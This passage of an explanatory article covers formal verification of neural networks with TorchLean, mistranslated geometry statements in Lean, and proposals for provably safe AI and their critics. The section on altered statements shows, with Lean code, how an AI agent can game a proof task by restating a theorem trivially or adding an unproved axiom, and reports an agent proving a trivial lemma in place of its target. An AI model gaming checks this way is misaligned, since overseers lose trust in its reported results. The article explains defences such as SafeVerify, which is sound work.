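| α-CROWN, in Python | 13 | 80.9 s |

The outside solver proved about twice as many properties as Lean did. Importing its slopes made Lean faster but did not help it prove more. On ten problems about ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, neither intervals in Lean nor α-CROWN in Python proved any. The Lean runs used ordinary 64-bit floats for speed, so these results also depend on arithmetic that Lean can't reason about.

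The control experiment used a network that steers a physical system towards a target state. To show that the system settles there, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and always falling as the system moves. A second network produces a candidate function, and a verifier has to prove that it meets these conditions over a whole region. George and colleagues timed one step, a search for points that break the conditions, on networks 100 units wide. PyTorch took about 0.015 seconds. TorchLean, using its own model of 32-bit arithmetic, took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long. TorchLean also computed an upper bound of about 0.187 on the training loss over a small region. These results are evidence that the tools work together, but they do not prove that a controller is stable.

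The third experiment was on physics-informed networks, which researchers train to satisfy an equation. One example was Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − ν ∂²u/∂x² = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity and ν its viscosity. If the network's output replaces u, the left-hand side is usually not exactly zero, and its value is called the residual. TorchLean computes intervals for the output and the derivatives that appear in the equation, then combines them to bound the residual. The second derivatives need a separate calculation because the backpropagation theorem covers only first derivatives. The method currently works for networks with few inputs and smooth operations. A small residual doesn't guarantee that the network is close to the true solution, which also depends on the starting and boundary conditions.

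All these networks are tiny compared with language models. Even ReProver has about 460,000 times as many parameters as the 650-parameter classifier, and the largest open language models, with a trillion or more, have over a billion times as many. More computing power alone would not close this gap, because interval bounds tend to get looser with every layer. TorchLean can compute bounds for a very small transformer, the type of network used in language models. But the TorchLean guide's list of operations with proved interval rules does not include softmax, which transformers use to set how much weight each word gets. Bounds that depend on softmax therefore don't count as proofs.

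### The trusted base

A TorchLean theorem is about the graph as Lean defines it. Applying the theorem to a running system means trusting several other things:

- The Lean definitions must describe the intended operations, and the stated property must be the one the user cares about.
- The kernel must be sound. When the certificate checker runs as an ordinary program, its verdict also depends on Lean's compiler, unless the kernel separately confirms the result.
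- A graph imported from Python must match the original program.
- The hardware must follow the same rules for 32-bit arithmetic as the Lean model. Some processors replace very small numbers with zero, and some compilers reorder sums, which can change the result.
- Functions such as exp and tanh can differ between systems, because the standard for floating-point arithmetic does not fully specify them. For precise bounds on these functions, TorchLean can call an outside library, Arb, which then becomes part of the trusted base.
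- If the network runs on a GPU, the GPU code and its drivers must be correct.

George and colleagues do not claim to have verified the GPU code. Lean's kernel can't inspect that code, so they test it against the Lean definitions and explicitly assume that the two agree where required. They also prove that FlashAttention, a fast way to compute the attention step in a transformer, gives the same result as ordinary attention. But their Lean version of FlashAttention leaves out the order in which a GPU would do the work, so the theorem doesn't show that any actual GPU program computes attention correctly.

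## How her argument relates to proposals for provably safe AI

Lean's kernel rejects invalid proof steps, but it can't check whether a formal statement faithfully translates what its author meant. This problem of statement fidelity has become more pressing now that language models write statements as well as proofs.

This problem is harder in proposals for provably safe AI. Under these proposals, an AI system could run only with a machine-checkable proof that it is safe, so the formal statement being proved has to describe part of the physical world and define what counts as harm.

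### Proofs of the wrong statement

In *MechGeo*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often plane geometry problems are mistranslated into Lean. They took 200 problems in ordinary language, including 43 from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote each one in a small geometry language, and fixed rules converted the result into Lean. All 200 statements compiled, but three experts compared them with the originals and, by majority vote, judged 157 faithful. An agent running on GPT-5.6-Sol then tried to prove or refute each statement.

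| Experts' judgment | Proved | Refuted | Ran out of time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 128 | 22 | 7 | 157 |
| Not faithful | 17 | 23 | 3 | 43 |
| Total | 145 | 45 | 10 | 200 |

The experts had judged 17 of the 145 statements with proofs, or about 12%, to be unfaithful. The kernel correctly accepted the proofs of those 17 statements, which are valid but don't solve the original problems.

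The experts also made mistakes, approving 22 statements that turned out to be false as written, mostly because the statements allowed figures that no reader would have in mind. One olympiad problem from 2007 asks for a proof that, in a parallelogram ABCD, a certain line through A bisects the angle DAB. People assume that a parallelogram isn't flat, but the Lean statement didn't require this. The agent found a counterexample with all four corners on one line, where the two angles that should be equal are 180° and 0°. Once the statement required that A, B and C not be on one line, the agent proved it.

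Trying to refute a statement is therefore a good test of it. The agent refuted 14 of the 43 olympiad statements, and after experts repaired them, it proved all 14. But this test catches only false statements. "D lies on BC" can mean that D is anywhere on the line through B and C, or only between them. If the problem refers to the whole line but the translation covers only the segment, the resulting theorem can be true but weaker than intended, so trying to refute it won't reveal the error.

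Anandkumar has also worked on this problem. She co-wrote the 2024 paper *Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry*, which Shen and colleagues cite for the point that neither the compiler nor a human reader reliably catches such errors. The paper's system used automated reasoning to fill in facts that a geometry problem shows only in its diagram.

### Guarding against altered statements and added axioms

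An AI agent can also change a correct statement. If its task is to produce a file that compiles, it may find that easier than proving the theorem. Suppose someone asks for a proof that a + b = b + a. Lean accepts both of these:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = a + b := rfl

axiom shortcut (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a
```

The theorem has the expected name, but its statement is only that a + b equals itself. The axiom has the right statement but no proof, and the agent could then use it to "prove" the real theorem.

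SafeVerify, an open-source tool, guards against both tricks. It checks that each theorem has the type it is supposed to have, which exposes the altered `swap`, and it rejects any proof that depends on an axiom outside an approved list, which exposes `shortcut`. It also has the kernel recheck the compiled proof, because Lean code can add a theorem to a file without the kernel checking it.

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes similar defences in Amazon's EasyProver. The system freezes the file up to and including the theorem's statement, so the agent can edit only the proof. A separate program then confirms that the proof has no gaps and uses only approved axioms. Under these rules, EasyProver proved 669 of 672 problems from a benchmark based on the Putnam mathematics competition.

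When Ganguly and colleagues moved on to ordinary programs, they had one agent write the specification and another prove it, so that the prover couldn't choose something easy to prove. The first agent can still misread the task. Also, the proofs are about a Lean translation of each program, not the original Rust code. The researchers checked on sample inputs that the two versions gave the same outputs, but did not prove them equivalent. Networks imported into TorchLean have the same weakness.

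*Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026), a system for mathematicians who formalize their own papers, separates the two kinds of check. A theorem becomes "verified" when it passes SafeVerify. Only a person can mark it "audited", meaning that the statement says what the author intended, and the mark disappears if the statement or anything it depends on changes. In the paper's case study, one AI agent needed correction after it proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of its target.

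### Two proposals for provably safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the strongest tool people have for controlling AI that is more intelligent than they are. No system, however capable, can prove a false theorem, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The checker for Metamath, another formal proof language, takes only 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI could therefore write a program together with a proof that it is safe, and a simple, trusted checker would verify the proof before the program could run. Secure hardware would enforce this requirement. A chip would not run a program without a valid proof, and a drone would not fly without one.

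They also argued that nothing weaker than a proof would be enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof. They reasoned that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This argument applies to a mathematical description of the computer. A real machine may have flaws that the description omits, so they also called for provably secure chips and sensors that detect tampering.

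Tegmark and Omohundro expected that most of the programs running under this regime would not be neural networks, whose inner workings they considered too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would rewrite these as ordinary code. TorchLean instead proves facts about the network itself. Its results cover only small networks, so they don't yet give much reason to doubt Tegmark and Omohundro's view of large ones.

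Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, brought several such proposals into one framework. Tegmark and Omohundro were among its 17 authors, as were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The framework has three parts:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
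- The **verifier** shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, either with a proof or with a limit on the probability of failure.

Anandkumar's Lean projects mostly contribute to the verifier in these proposals. LeanDojo and the tools that followed it help find proofs, and TorchLean checks claims about what a network computes. None of them provides a world model or a definition of harm.

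Her neural operators predict physical systems, such as the weather, and might one day form part of a world model. But Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, and human experts would have to audit the whole model for it to reach level 3. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes training world models that are open to formal analysis from the start. TorchLean's bounds on physics-informed networks are a small step in that direction, since they limit how far a network's output can depart from a physical equation.

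Both proposals are largely about keeping control of AI that could threaten human survival. Anandkumar is not an author of either, and her examples are surgical robots, vehicles and scientific models. Her use of Lean doesn't imply that she shares the proposals' aims.

### What a proof about a drone would need

Anandkumar has named drones as one use for guarantees, and both proposals also mention drones. Suppose a small neural network controls a delivery drone's brakes, and the drone is flying straight towards a person. The numbers in this example are invented, but a real proof would need similar ones.

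| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| World model | The drone flies at up to 10 m/s. Its brakes take effect within 0.2 seconds and slow it by at least 5 m/s every second. People walk at up to 2 m/s. The distance sensor is wrong by at most 0.5 m. |
| Safety specification | The drone is never moving when it is less than 2 m from a person. |
| Verifier | A proof that the specification holds for every movement the world model allows. |

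At top speed, the drone travels 2 m before the brakes take effect and another 10 m before it stops. This takes 2.2 seconds, in which the person can walk 4.4 m towards it. Adding the 2 m margin and the 0.5 m sensor error gives 18.9 m, so the network must brake whenever the sensor reads 18.9 m or less.

That last requirement concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. TorchLean could in principle prove that a small network meets it, and Lean could check the arithmetic behind it. But the figure of 18.9 m comes from the world model. If a tailwind weakens the braking to 4 m/s every second, the drone needs 14.5 m and 2.7 seconds to stop, and the person walks 5.4 m in that time. Together they cover 19.9 m, but they may be only 18.4 m apart when braking starts. The drone can hit the person even though the theorem about the network is still true. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that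 without a world model, a proof can cover a system's outputs but not their consequences.

Writing the specification also takes care. The specification applies only to a moving drone, because a person can always walk up to a hovering one. It doesn't cover a parcel falling on someone's head or a drone filming through bedroom windows.

Drones are still one of the easier cases, because engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, such as a rule that a drone must stay inside a safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast this with a requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who acts on it and how, and people disagree about what harm is. A simpler substitute, such as a list of banned topics, may work in normal use but fail when a capable system searches for ways around it.

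### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that strong guarantees against major AI threats are unlikely in the near term. His main objection was that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. It showed that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cited an analysis that attributed roughly a fifth of the risk to software. The tailwind in the drone example is also a risk from outside the software.

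He also thought the most serious threats were too complex to model. He argued that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A simulation would also need accurate starting data, and a multi-year project at Google had mapped only a millionth of a human brain. Dickson accepted that AI would help find proofs, but saw little sign that it would soon help with models and measurements.

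Even a perfect proof might not apply to the actual machine. A buyer can check that a proof about a DNA synthesizer is valid, but can't easily check that the wiring matches the design in the proof or that nobody has added a back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on at all. Dickson concluded that such guarantees would require continual physical inspections, which AI companies would be unlikely to accept.

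Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered part of this. A world model can include the chance that it is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe in the model stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A drone that makes ten decisions a second takes 6,000 steps in a ten-minute flight, so the guarantee is about 99.4% if ε is one in a million, but only about 55% if ε is one in ten thousand. Someone still has to justify the value of ε with evidence from real flights.

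They also replied that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for stating assumptions, but stating them doesn't make them more accurate. They further argued that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. But such models might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can check.

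Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not with the conclusion. He wrote that people don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. He wanted to begin with infrastructure, for example by proving that a chip can't leak its cryptographic keys. Another commenter thought Dickson had attacked a much stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues had made. They had suggested DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain known pathogens, and proving that doesn't require simulating a human body.

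A further comment raised a problem that remains even when everything is software. A programmer can prove that a program behaves as specified, but a sequence of innocent-looking requests from that program might trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of every system the program might contact.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that some of the limits are fundamental. Young reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. This result concerns the hardest cases, so Omohundro's answer about designing for verification applies here too.

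Omohundro had expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD in theorem proving by 2026, and to make verification much less laborious. Much of that has happened. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, and had found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such work used to take experts years. These results support Omohundro's plan for infrastructure, but Dickson had expected progress on proofs, and his objections about biology and physical machines still stand. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, took a similar position. He welcomed verified software but denied that it could replace other work on AI safety.

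### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, with a "gatekeeper" to hold back anything unverified. ARIA hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers.

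ARIA has since moved the £18 million it had set aside for developing specialised AI into verification tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. ARIA later cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its priority. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, she gave a further reason for the change in direction, which was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

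ARIA's existing projects on proofs about physical systems will run to their planned end, and ARIA did not say that such proofs had failed. The new priority favours problems with simpler world models, since people design software and can describe it exactly. It also has a precedent in HACMS, a US defence programme that put formally verified software in a helicopter, where the software withstood sustained attacks by security testers. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027.

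Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore includes work on tools that show people counterexamples and hidden assumptions, much as Shen and colleagues' agent did with the flat parallelogram. Ammann's list of unsolved problems also includes Dickson's question of how an outsider can know that a proof is about a particular machine and not some other one.
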